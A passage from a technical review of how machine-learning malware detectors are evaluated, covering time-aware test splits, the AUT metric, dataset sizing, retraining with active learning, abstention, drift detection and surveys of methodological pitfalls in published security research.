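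The length of the test window also affects the A-AUT. Drebin's 0.72 is much higher than the 0.50 that Kan and colleagues found over four years in a collection of the same size and period. The two studies' first-year AUTs were nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.72. The results differ after that because Chow and colleagues trained a new detector for every test year, while Kan and colleagues kept using the one from 2014. With one-year windows, the A-AUT measures only how well a detector does in its first year after training.

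Longer test windows would capture more of a detector's decay, but they leave fewer splits. Six years of data allow only four splits with one year of training and two of testing. The test periods also overlap (2015–2016, 2016–2017 and so on), so an unusual year can affect two scores, and the standard deviation may understate how much results would vary between unrelated periods.

Researchers can use the A-AUT for scores other than F1. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of how attackers evade malware detectors, reports it for F1 and for the success rate of attacks over three years.

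### Months with few samples

A monthly score is less reliable when it is based on fewer apps. As a rule of thumb, Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps in each test period. If a tenth of those are malware, recall is measured on 100 apps, and a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The errors partly cancel over 24 months, so the average recall is accurate to about two points, but a jump from one month to the next may be due to chance.

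Transcendent has only 75 samples for December 2016. If that figure includes goodware, the month has about seven or eight malicious apps, and missing one more would lower recall by about 13 points. Even if all 75 are malicious, the margin of error for recall is around 11 points.

The first TESSERACT collection also had fewer apps in its last three months, and Pendlebury and colleagues attribute part of the drop in their detectors' scores in those months to this. Those months make up about 11% of the 24-month AUT, so if their scores were 0.3 too low, the AUT would be about 0.03 too low. Longer test periods would contain more apps, but they could also hide when a detector starts to fail.

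#### Weighting periods by their size

Ponte and colleagues object that the AUT gives a tiny test period as much influence as a large one. In their example, a detector has an F1 score of 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on a period with 100. The AUT is 0.4, even though the low score rests on two files. They propose weighting each period by its number of files instead:

T = sum of (files in period i / all files) × F1 in period i

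This gives 0.8 × 100/102, or 0.78.

They applied this measure to the 30 Windows detectors in EXE-Bench, all trained on programs from 2017 or earlier. The test programs date from January 2019 to April 2022, divided into ten four-month periods. EMBER GBDT was still the best, but its score fell from 0.99 on the random split to 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had the second-best score on the random split, also 0.99 after rounding. Over time it scored 0.52, lower than 20 of the other detectors.

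Time is only one possible reason for these losses, because the later programs come from a different collection. Ponte and colleagues also dated these programs by the timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can falsify. The top six detectors' scores went up and down between periods instead of falling steadily.

The weighting solves the problem of tiny periods but can give a large one too much influence. The last of the ten periods contains 18,864 of about 43,500 programs, so it accounts for 43% of the weighted score but less than 6% of the AUT. If a detector scores 0.8 in the first nine periods and 0.4 in the last, its AUT is 0.78 but its weighted score is 0.63. A detector that scores 0.4 until the end of 2021 and 0.8 in early 2022 has an AUT of only 0.42 but a weighted score of 0.57.

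The weighted score is appropriate if the number of files in each period reflects how many the detector would have to scan in real use. Here it probably reflects when the collection's creator gathered the programs, in early 2022. Users need protection in every month, however many files researchers later collect from it, which is a reason to weight months equally. Researchers can then deal with months that have few files by sampling more files or merging neighbouring periods. If they can do neither, they can publish each period's size with its score so that readers can calculate either average.

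### How many apps a test needs

Chow and colleagues found no explanation for the size of APIGraph, Transcendent or any of the other datasets they surveyed. Sampling statistics can provide a starting point for choosing a size. Estimating the share of apps that request a certain permission to within five percentage points requires about 385 randomly chosen apps, and estimating it to within one point requires about 9,600. These numbers are nearly the same whether the population has one million apps or 25 million.

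DADA (Debiased Android Datasets) is a sampling method based on this principle. It sets a maximum error for several characteristics, such as app size and release year, and holds each to a stricter standard because a bad estimate becomes more likely as the number of estimates grows. It does not treat malicious and harmless apps separately. In *Dada*, Miranda and Viet Triem Tong also provide a collection of both kinds of app for other researchers' experiments.

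Chow and colleagues compared DADA with two modified versions on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, drawing three samples with each method. One version calculates the required number for each class separately. The other, called STAS, also increases the goodware to nine times the malware. The last two columns give the mean A-AUT.

| Method | Malware | Goodware | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
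| DADA | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Each class separately | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| STAS | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The DADA sample of almost 27,000 apps is large enough to describe Google Play apps in general, but it includes only 206 malicious apps over three years, an average of fewer than six a month. That is far too few to train a detector or measure its recall, so the sample's total size can make results seem more precise than they are.

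Scores are lower for STAS than in the middle row mainly because STAS reduces the share of malware from 42% to 10%. Size has little to do with the difference, since both have the same number of malicious apps. The higher scores in the middle row are therefore another example of spatial bias.

Chow and colleagues criticise DADA for breaking C3 because only 0.8% of its apps are malware. However, a sample drawn without regard to class should roughly reproduce the share of malware in the population, here the Google Play apps in AndroZoo. For a scanner that checks Google Play, 0.8% may be more realistic than 10%. The larger STAS sample is still better for measuring recall and the false-positive rate, which researchers can use to calculate precision at 0.8% malware.

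Even a large enough sample may not represent every kind of malware. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that STAS may under-represent rare families because it controls only general characteristics of the apps. Controlling for families as well would require reliable family labels for the whole population, and those don't exist.

### Which comparisons remain valid

More papers now follow the TESSERACT rules. *DRMD* (2025), for example, presents a detector based on reinforcement learning, states all three constraints and reports AUTs. But two papers that follow these rules can still differ in their apps, labels, training years and test length. The gap of up to 0.20 between APIGraph and Transcendent is larger than most differences between detectors in the same table. So if two papers tested on different collections, a higher AUT in one is not evidence of a better detector.

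Comparisons within one study are much safer, because the researchers can train and test every detector on the same files. The competition described in *DeepTrust* does this for detectors from different teams. It has a common training set of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and four test rounds of 25,000 apps each, a tenth of them malware. The winner is the best entry on those apps, but the competition uses only one training period, and another period might have produced a different winner.

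Readers can still partly compare papers that use different collections if both papers test the same older detector. In Chow and colleagues' yearly averages, Ramda scored 0.15 below Drebin on both APIGraph and Transcendent, and MalScan scored 0.16 below Drebin on both. These differences hardly changed, even though the scores themselves differed by at least 0.15 between collections. Smaller differences were less consistent. HCC was 0.03 ahead of Drebin on APIGraph and level with it on Transcendent, while DeepDrebin was 0.02 ahead on one and 0.02 behind on the other.

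The agreement depends on averaging over several training years. In single years on Transcendent, MalScan scored between 0.33 below Drebin and 0.03 above it. A shared reference detector therefore helps compare two papers only if both tested it over several time-ordered splits. Even then, only large differences are likely to hold for other apps.

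## Retuning, retraining and abstaining

In most of the time-ordered tests described so far, the detector is trained once and then left unchanged for two to four years. Few security companies would go that long without retraining. Saul and colleagues describe periodic retraining on samples labelled by experts as the main technique against concept drift. Drebin's fall from 0.91 on a random split to 0.58 on a time-ordered one may therefore exaggerate the loss for users of a maintained detector.

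Pendlebury and colleagues treat the test without retraining as a baseline, relevant mainly to developers who lack the resources to label and retrain often. They also measure how much of the lost performance a developer can recover and how much work that takes.

### Choosing the training ratio

The cheapest measure needs no new labels. Training on a larger share of malware makes a detector catch more malware and raise more false alarms, so Pendlebury and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the best share using only the training data:

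1. Split the training year by date. In their experiments, the first eight months served for training and the last four for validation, with a realistic 10% malware in the validation months.
2. Train a detector on 10% malware and calculate its AUT, the average score over time, on the validation months.
3. Discard some of the goodware from the eight months so that the share of malware rises by a fixed step, such as five percentage points, and train again. The algorithm tries to keep the harmless apps the detector is least certain about, because they lie near the boundary between the classes.
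4. If the new detector has a higher AUT than the best so far, and its error rate is within a chosen limit, record its share of malware.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 50% malware, then train the final detector on the whole year with the recorded share.

The user chooses whether to maximise F1, precision or recall, with a limit on the errors that choice could increase. The limit was a 5% false-positive rate for recall, a 15% false-negative rate for precision and a 10% overall error rate for F1. The table gives the results for F1 over the 24 test months.

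| Detector | Malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 | 0.53 |
| Drebin | 10% | 965 | 3,851 | 0.58 |
| Drebin | 25% | 2,156 | 2,815 | 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin | 10% | 968 | 3,291 | 0.64 |
| DeepDrebin | 25% | 2,284 | 2,346 | 0.65 |

MaMaDroid gained most, but its total errors also rose, from 5,963 to 6,849. Its F1 score improved because it caught 3,000 more malicious apps, which outweighed 3,886 more false alarms. That balance depends on the share of malware in the test. The false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 6.4%, so if only 1% of the apps were malware, the same change would lower F1 from about 0.25 to 0.15.

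Tuning on four months of validation data did not always find the best share of malware. The algorithm chose 25% malware for F1, but Drebin's AUT was higher with the 50% it chose for recall (0.64 compared with 0.62). A developer could have learned that 50% was better only by looking at the test results.

Kan and colleagues removed the 50% cap and tested the algorithm over four years. For Drebin, it chose training data with 55% malware, which raised AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51 while false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. Drebin raised about 1.5 extra false alarms for each additional malicious app it caught in the first two years, and more than five in the last two. DeepDrebin's AUT rose more, from 0.49 to 0.53, with 20% malware.

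The error limits did not hold either. When the goal was recall, the algorithm chose a training set of 95% malware for both detectors, while keeping the false-positive rate in the validation months to at most 5%. Over the four test years, Drebin flagged about 27% of the harmless apps and DeepDrebin about 48%. Kan and colleagues recommend repeating the tuning regularly. When they ran the algorithm on data from 2015 or 2016, it chose 35% malware for both detectors.

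Tuning also raised the AUT slightly outside Android, from 0.80 to 0.83 for the Windows programs in EMBER and from 0.97 to 0.98 for Hidost's PDF files.

### Labelling the least certain apps

Retraining on new software requires labels for it. Active learning reduces the work by choosing which samples experts should label. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, gives each app a score:

uncertainty = 1 − probability of the class the detector chose

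Pendlebury and colleagues had each detector classify a month's apps, added the apps with the highest uncertainty to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained the detector before the next month. Each detector therefore classified a month's apps before it was trained on any of their labels. An app that the detector rates 95% likely to be harmless has an uncertainty of 0.05. The maximum is 0.5, for an app rated equally likely to be malicious or harmless.

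| Apps labelled each month | Labels over 24 months | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random split, for comparison | – | 0.91 | 0.83 |

For Drebin, retraining with 709 labels recovered about 40% of the performance difference between the random split and the detector that was never retrained, and 3,589 labels recovered about 60%. Labelling every app recovered a little over 70%, no more than labelling a quarter of them. Testing a detector without retraining therefore greatly overstates the loss for a company that retrains every month, but even with full retraining, the detector performs worse than the random split suggests.

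Tuning the training ratio can also reduce the number of labels a detector needs. When Pendlebury and colleagues chose a new ratio every month, MaMaDroid scored 0.68 with 3,589 labels, the same score as with all 71,988 labels at a fixed 10% ratio. Drebin gained almost nothing from monthly tuning, because the chosen ratios averaged about 15%, close to the original 10%.

#### What analysts can handle

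Miller and colleagues estimated that an average company could label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine days and 3,589 would take 45, spread over two years. Labelling all 71,988 apps would take 900 days, which is longer than the two-year period.

These apps are only a small sample of the software released in those years, though. A market that receives 10,000 apps a day would have to label 100 of them to cover 1%. Kaspersky alone found 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, according to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. At 80 a day, a company could examine fewer than 4% of them. It might not need to examine more, because 80 labels a day is far more than the 30 or so a month that already helped Drebin. The experiments don't show whether a detector needs a certain share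 of apps to be labelled or a certain number.

#### Four years of upkeep

Kan and colleagues repeated the experiment over 48 months.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over 48 months | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random split, for comparison | – | 0.85 | 0.84 |

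With a small labelling budget, Drebin still decayed, but more slowly. When Kan and colleagues labelled 1% of the apps, Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first two years and, by subtraction, about 0.54 in the last two. With all the labels, it declined only slightly. DeepDrebin's AUT stayed at around 0.65 throughout with 1% of the labels.

Retraining can also change which detector is better. Over the first two years, DeepDrebin led Drebin by 0.64 to 0.61 when neither was updated, but Drebin led by 0.72 to 0.66 when both received 1% of the labels. A company that plans to retrain should therefore compare detectors under its own retraining schedule. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a suitable design, which compares each method with one detector that is never retrained and another that is retrained on every label. The design measures both F1 and recall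 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Labels that arrive late

Both TESSERACT studies assume that every label is correct and available by the end of the month. This is plausible for 30 apps that experts examine by hand, but for 3,000 apps a company would probably depend on antivirus engines, which often detect new malware late. Miller and colleagues' detector caught far less malware when they retrained it only with the labels available at the time. The results for small budgets are therefore more credible than those for full retraining, which Pendlebury and colleagues present as an ideal upper bound.

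The same assumption is common outside malware research. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of data streams in general, calls it a strong assumption and distinguishes the first prediction for an item from a later one made before its label arrives. Suppose an app arrives in March and its label in June. The detector may classify the app as harmless in March, learn from other labels in April, and flag it in May. The paper scores the first prediction. This is the right choice for malware, because the user may have installed the app in March.

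Waiting for better labels has a drawback too, because the training samples get older. Amalapuram and colleagues found that wrong labels do lasting harm when a detector trains repeatedly on the same stored samples. Their system, SEED, therefore keeps new samples out of this store for 1, 3 or 11 months while the labels settle. The longest delay should give the most reliable labels, but the stored malware is then almost a year old.

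*ADAPT* (2025) retrains a detector using its own predictions as provisional labels. The detector can then adjust to gradual changes without waiting for an analyst to label new samples. But if the detector confidently classifies a new malware family as harmless, retraining may reinforce the mistake.

### Abstaining from a verdict

A detector can also reject its low-confidence predictions and set those apps aside for an analyst. Pendlebury and colleagues call this classification with rejection. It raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 over 24 months without retraining, but it left 10,283 apps, about 14% of the total, for analysts to judge.

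The 0.72 covers only the apps that Drebin classified. Leaving out the others can inflate a detector's score, just as removing grayware from a test set can. In a hypothetical example, a detector scans 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It catches 60, misses 40 and raises 30 false alarms. It then sets aside its 150 least certain verdicts, which include 20 of the correct detections, 30 of the misses and 20 of the false alarms. The F1 score depends on how these 150 apps are counted.

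| Treatment of the 150 apps | F1 |
|---|---|
| Detector judges them after all | 0.63 |
| Researcher leaves them out of the score | 0.80 |
| User installs all of them | 0.53 |
| User blocks all of them | 0.60 |
| Analyst judges all of them correctly | 0.90 |

No user of this detector would get a score of 0.80. With enough analysts the system does better than that, but without them it does worse than if the detector had never abstained. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore report the number of apps set aside, which they call the quarantine cost, next to the score.

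Abstention made more work for analysts than active learning did, and gave a lower score. With active learning, Drebin scored 0.78 on all the apps and needed 3,589 labels, whereas with abstention it scored 0.72 on only the apps it classified and left 10,283 for analysts to check. But abstention offers protection that active learning does not, because a scanner can hold back a suspicious app until an analyst checks it. In the active-learning experiments, the detector's first classification stood even if it was little better than a guess.

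Abstention can also lower the score. MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 after it set aside 3,595 apps. F1 does not count goodware that the detector correctly passes, so it falls when a detector sets aside many of its correct detections and few of its mistakes. This probably happened to MaMaDroid, which caught only about a fifth of the malware to begin with. After tuning, abstention raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.53 to 0.68, but the detector set aside 24,390 apps, a third of the total.

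Kan and colleagues tested a newer method, also called Transcendent, which compares each app with earlier labelled examples of the class the detector assigned it and rejects apps that fit poorly. With rejection, DeepDrebin's AUT over the first two years was 0.78, up from 0.64, but by subtraction it was only about 0.45 over the next two. Rejecting 29,391 apps over the four years raised Drebin's AUT by 0.04, while labelling 1,993 raised it by 0.14.

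### Whether low confidence reveals mistakes

Active learning and abstention both depend on a detector being less certain when it is wrong. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro tested this with their AURORA framework. They used an extended version of Chow and colleagues' Google Play collection, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten detectors and several Transcendent variants on apps from 2021 and retrained them every month with 400 new labels. Some detectors have more than one way to measure confidence, which gave 16 combinations to compare over 30 months.

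One of AURORA's measures is the share of a month's mistakes that occur among the 400 least certain apps. Choosing 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the mistakes on average. For the 16 combinations, the share was between 17% and 31%, so uncertainty helped find mistakes, but more than two-thirds of them were outside the 400 apps for every combination.

Some detectors even had a higher error rate where they were most confident. DRMD, which had the highest F1 score (0.44), misclassified 13% of the 1% of apps it was most certain of, which was more than its error rate over all apps. To measure how well confidence ranks all of a detector's verdicts, AURORA accepts a month's verdicts in order of confidence and averages the error rate among the accepted ones over every possible cut-off. It then subtracts the average that a perfect ranking would give, so 0 is the best possible score. DeepDrebin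 had the best ranking but the fourth-highest F1 score.

Herzog and colleagues also let the detectors abstain, using a confidence threshold meant to set aside 400 apps a month. The F1 score on the remaining apps fell for nine of the 16 combinations. The way confidence was measured could determine whether F1 rose or fell, even when the verdicts were identical. HCC's F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with the ordinary class probability but rose to 0.43 with a score based on similar training apps, although that version also set aside more apps. F1 rose by 0.06 to 0.07 for all four Transcendent variants.

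The workload was hard to control. The researchers reset the threshold every month using the previous six months' uncertainty scores, which requires no labels. They aimed to set aside 11.7% of apps, but the actual share ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the combination.

#### Upkeep on a harder collection

Even with monthly retraining, every combination in this collection lost 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month. Drebin's F1 averaged only 0.30, even though the 400 labels covered more than a tenth of the apps. In Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment, it had reached 0.80 with a tenth of the apps labelled.

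The difference seems to come largely from the dataset. Herzog and colleagues also tested some of the detectors on older datasets with the same number of labels per month. The best F1 score was 0.93 on APIGraph, 0.90 on Transcendent's dataset and 0.85 on one drawn from AndroZoo. Performance on these datasets declined only slightly, held steady or improved. The newer dataset takes both classes from Google Play, uses upload dates and includes malware flagged by only two engines. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, but it casts doubt on the idea that a few hundred labels a month are enough to keep any detector accurate.

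Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that they assume immediate, correct labels for the 400 apps. A company that can label 80 samples a day could handle that many, but late or wrong labels would probably lower these scores further.

### Retraining only when software changes

A developer can save work by retraining only when a drift detector signals that the software has changed. The most common kind detects a rise in the malware detector's error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this has limited use for malware, because nobody can calculate the error rate until the true labels arrive. In Botacin and Gomes's simulation, which relied on such drift detectors, long label delays made retraining useless.

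Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested methods that look only at the files. They sorted Android malware by date into batches of 50. Their best method, a one-class support vector machine, learns the region in which most of a batch lies and calculates

r = samples outside the region / samples inside it

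It then calculates r for the next batch using the same region. If the two values differ by more than a set threshold, it signals drift and learns a new region.

A neural network that was never retrained had an accuracy of 0.825. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 0.967. Retraining it only when a drift detector gave a signal resulted in an accuracy of 0.949 with over 65% fewer retrainings. With two other drift detectors, accuracy was 0.948 with about 58% fewer retrainings and 0.938 with about 69% fewer.

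These figures are weak evidence of how well malware detection works in use. The network had to tell one malware family from another, and the data included no goodware. Each model trained on only 60 samples, so the one that was never retrained started with very little information. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose the networks' settings on the test samples, because the batches were too small for a separate validation set. They describe the results as an upper bound rather than the product of a realistic procedure.

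The method can detect drift without labels, but training a new model in response requires them. In the experiment, a new model trained on 30 labelled samples from a batch and immediately classified the other 20. If those labels took three months to arrive, the old model would have to stay in use for that long after the signal. A signal based only on the files also may not reflect how well the detector works. If harmless apps adopt a new advertising component, the files change, but the detector may still work well. Malware that closely imitates existing harmless apps may not trigger a signal at all.

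## How common the flaws are in published work

Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers to find out how common these flaws are. The papers apply machine learning to computer security, and all appeared within the previous ten years at one of the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS.

### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

The table lists the ten pitfalls, and its last column gives the share of papers in which each one was present throughout the experiments and was not corrected.

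| Pitfall | Meaning | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The system learns patterns unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
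| Inappropriate baseline | Few or no other methods for comparison | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores do not suit the intended use | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | No discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | No account of attacks on the system itself | 17% |

Other papers only partly avoided a pitfall, because the researchers had dealt with some of its effects but not all. Counting these partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Unsuitable performance measures, lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half.

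Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The shares in the table add up to an average of 2.8 per paper, so some papers must reach three only when milder cases are counted. The papers discussed 22% of the pitfall instances.

Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Before disputes were settled, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Values above 0.8 count as reliable. The reviewers therefore applied the definitions consistently, although others might reject the definitions themselves.

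When the reviewers could not tell whether a paper had a pitfall, they decided in the paper's favour, so some of the shares are probably too low. Biased parameter selection, for example, is hard to spot in a paper that doesn't explain how the researchers chose their settings.

### Replies from the papers' authors

Arp, Quiring and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 135 authors of the reviewed papers and received 49 replies, which covered 13 of the 30 papers. On average, respondents agreed with the findings 63% of the time. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and they accepted 2.77 on average. Authors who disliked the survey may have been less likely to reply, so agreement among all 135 could be lower.

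Most respondents thought lab-only evaluation (92%), the base-rate fallacy (77%), unsuitable performance measures (69%) and sampling bias (69%) were frequent in security papers. However, the reviewers had found the base-rate fallacy fully present in only 10% of the papers they examined. The two groups may have understood the term differently, or the respondents may have been thinking of a wider range of papers.

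Respondents were less sure that researchers could easily avoid the pitfalls. The share who thought so was 62% for unsuitable performance measures and biased parameter selection, and 46% for the base-rate fallacy. For data snooping, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. Arp, Quiring and colleagues concluded that researchers still lacked a shared understanding of some pitfalls.

### What the survey means for malware detection

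Only six of the 30 papers are about malware detection, and the rest cover subjects such as network intrusion, software vulnerabilities and online scams. Six papers are too few to estimate how common a flaw is in malware research. If four of them had a flaw, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%, even if the six had been a random sample.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked through ten years of conference papers and picked 30 in which machine learning was prominent. The sample was not random, and they acknowledge that it may be biased, but they point out that many of the papers are highly cited. The results therefore describe influential work at selective conferences. Papers in less selective journals, which the survey did not cover, may have more flaws.

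The six malware papers include Drebin and TESSERACT. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, so TESSERACT must have too, although its purpose was to remove experimental bias. Even careful work can therefore have three pitfalls, and some are hard to avoid. For example, researchers can't obtain perfect malware labels, and they may have ethical reasons for not testing an attack on real users.

The number of pitfalls also doesn't measure how much a score was inflated. Near-duplicate images barely changed the accuracy on Malimg, whereas a random split raised Drebin's F1 score by about 0.33. Some pitfalls lead to wrong conclusions without changing the score. Kitsune, an intrusion detector that combines several neural networks, caught 88.2% of the attack traffic in one dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that a simple rule, which raises an alarm when the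 number of packets in ten seconds is unusually high or low, caught 99.6%. Leaving out this comparison didn't raise Kitsune's score, but it made a complex system look necessary.

### A survey of Android datasets

A later survey by Chow and colleagues covers only Android malware. They started with two early datasets, Malgenome and Drebin, and collected papers from the same four conferences that cited them. They added the first 100 Google Scholar results for "Android Malware Detection" and then followed the citations of each further dataset they found. They reviewed 527 papers and identified 42 datasets, which 154 of the papers used. They judged each dataset by five criteria.

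| Criterion | Result for the 42 datasets |
|---|---|
| Considers which type of date to use for sampling | 33 did not |
| Tested on several time-ordered splits | 7 were |
| Takes apps from a single source | More than half mixed sources |
| Large enough to be statistically representative | 17 were, but none explained its size |
| Uses a VirusTotal threshold of 2 | 7 did |

Forty of the datasets (95%) broke three or more of the recommendations. The exceptions were the TESSERACT and Transcendent collections.

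One objection to the 95% figure is that Chow and colleagues proposed these recommendations in the same paper. The datasets date from 2012 to 2023, so their creators could not have known the recommendations. Two of the survey's authors, Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro, also helped create both exceptions, so it is not surprising that those datasets came closest to meeting the recommendations.

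Some of the criteria are also poor measures of dataset quality. A dataset failed the threshold criterion if experts had labelled its apps by hand, even though such labels may be more reliable than labels based on two antivirus detections. The criterion on time-ordered splits applies to the paper that introduced a dataset, but later researchers can split the same apps differently. The violations also don't all matter equally. In Chow and colleagues' experiments, taking malware and goodware from different markets greatly inflated some scores, but lowering the threshold from 15 to 4 made no significant difference over the whole test.

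The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that few datasets follow the new recommendations, but weak evidence that 95% of datasets produce badly inflated scores.

### Signs of change since 2019

We can also check for change without relying on the new rules, because the same list gives the numbers of malicious and harmless apps in most of the datasets. Of the 15 datasets with these counts from papers published up to 2018, four had at most 15% malware. Of the 14 from 2020 to 2023, after TESSERACT appeared, five did, so there was little change overall.

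All five of the later datasets, however, had close to 10% malware, the ratio that TESSERACT recommends for Android, and all five came from the four leading security conferences. Two other datasets from those conferences had 27% and 52%, and the seven from elsewhere had between 21% and 54%. Researchers seem to have adopted the recommendation only in papers at the leading conferences. But the sample is small, and three of the five datasets share authors with TESSERACT, so the change may partly reflect one research group's practice. Researchers can also correct the ratio by discarding some of the malware before testing.

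No one has repeated the 30-paper survey to show whether the flaws are becoming more or less common. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It brought the pitfalls to a wider audience but reports the same figures for the same papers.

The closest follow-up to the first survey is a review by Evertz and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that survey. It covered 72 papers on language models from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances they contained, compared with 22% in the earlier survey. The lower figure doesn't show that researchers have become less open about their methods, because the list of pitfalls was different, the papers also came from software engineering conferences, and malware detection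 was not among their main topics.

#### Recent Android papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 range from full adoption of the recommendations to none. *More Is Never Less* (2026), on a detector designed so that attackers cannot fool it by adding harmless content, is an example of full adoption. Its dataset, an extended version of Chow and colleagues' Google Play collection, Hypercube, includes upload dates and is 10% malware. The detector trains on apps from 2021, and those from the first half of 2022 serve only for validation.

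Other papers adopt some of the recommendations. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) tests on 3,600 harmless and 400 malicious apps from 2024, all newer than the training data. But the malware comes from MalwareBazaar, a repository of malware samples, so the harmless apps must come from another source. The paper also requires at least 15 detections for each malicious app, which excludes malware that few engines recognise.

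The same paper reports that at most 0.02% of apps had an inconsistent date and treats both upload dates and VirusTotal's first-submission dates as reliable. It checked each date against the newest Android function in the app, because an app can't be older than a function it calls. This check finds only dates that are too early, so it can't detect the late dates that are likely when someone submits an old app to VirusTotal for the first time.

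*Don't Trust Us* (2026) uses test apps from the last quarter of 2025 and validation apps from the quarter before. The time order is realistic, but 43% of the test apps are malware. At that share, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 has a precision of 0.97, compared with 0.83 when 10% of the apps are malware.

*Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026) compares two versions of a detector on a random split, then trains on the first year of a decade of data and tests on the later years. The random-split result is not a forecast of how well the detector would work on future malware.

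Some papers still use a random split as their only or main test. *MaSS-Droid* trains on a random 70% of its apps and tests on the rest. Its three sources, one of them the Drebin collection, together contain 15,906 malicious and 6,853 harmless apps, or 70% malware. On a test set with that share, a program that flagged every app would have an F1 score of 0.82. The paper also tests on a separate collection that was not used for tuning, which is better than relying on the random split alone.

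*MaSS-Droid* and *ShielDroid* (2026) use a stratified split, which gives the training and test sets the same class proportions as the whole dataset. *ShielDroid* presents this as a way to reduce bias towards the largest class. Stratifying does keep a rare class from ending up almost entirely in one set, but if the dataset's class ratio is unrealistic, the test set's ratio will be too.

These papers are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of researchers follow the recommendations. They do show that a paper can follow one of the recommendations, on time order or on the share of malware, without following the other.

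#### Reviews and Windows research

Researchers who criticise earlier evaluations don't always agree on the remedy. In *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2026) object to small, old and unbalanced datasets. They rebuilt 18 Android detectors and compared them on 124,000 newer apps, half of them malware. The best detector had an accuracy above 98%.

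A balanced dataset prevents a detector from getting high accuracy by always choosing the larger class, but it breaks TESSERACT's rule for the proportion of malware in the test set. If a detector with 98% accuracy were equally accurate on malware and benign apps, its precision would be about 0.84 when 10% of the apps are malware and 0.33 when 1% are. The comparison between detectors may still be fair, because all of them were tested on the same apps.

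*Deep learning-based android malware detection under realistic evaluation constraints* (Hussain, Ab Razak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 technical studies from 2021 to 2026. Most described their data and reported the usual scores, but evidence on attacks, reproducibility and practical use was inconsistent. For their own experiments, Hussain and colleagues used cross-validation on CICMalDroid 2020, whose apps date from 2018 according to Chow and colleagues' list. They tested how stable the detectors are, including when some features are missing, but not how well they handle newer malware.

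Research on Windows malware seems to be further behind. Ponte and colleagues found that existing evaluations of Windows detectors largely ignored change over time. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of detectors that convert programs into images, reports that many recent methods rely on outdated datasets and that few papers reserve the test set for the final evaluation. Alharbi and Syed's plan is a sign of progress. It cites the pitfalls by their numbers in Arp, Quiring and colleagues' list and includes a random split only to contrast it with the time-ordered one.

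### Why older methods persist

One reason for these flaws is that researchers want to compare a new detector with published ones. *JDroid*, for example, lists accuracies of 98.41%, 99.47% and 95.32% for earlier detectors tested on different data. Chow and colleagues call this practice "comparison on paper" and warn that it cannot show which method is better. It also makes detectors tested under realistic conditions look worse. HCC averaged an F1 score of only 0.46 on Hypercube, which would look like a failure next to those figures.

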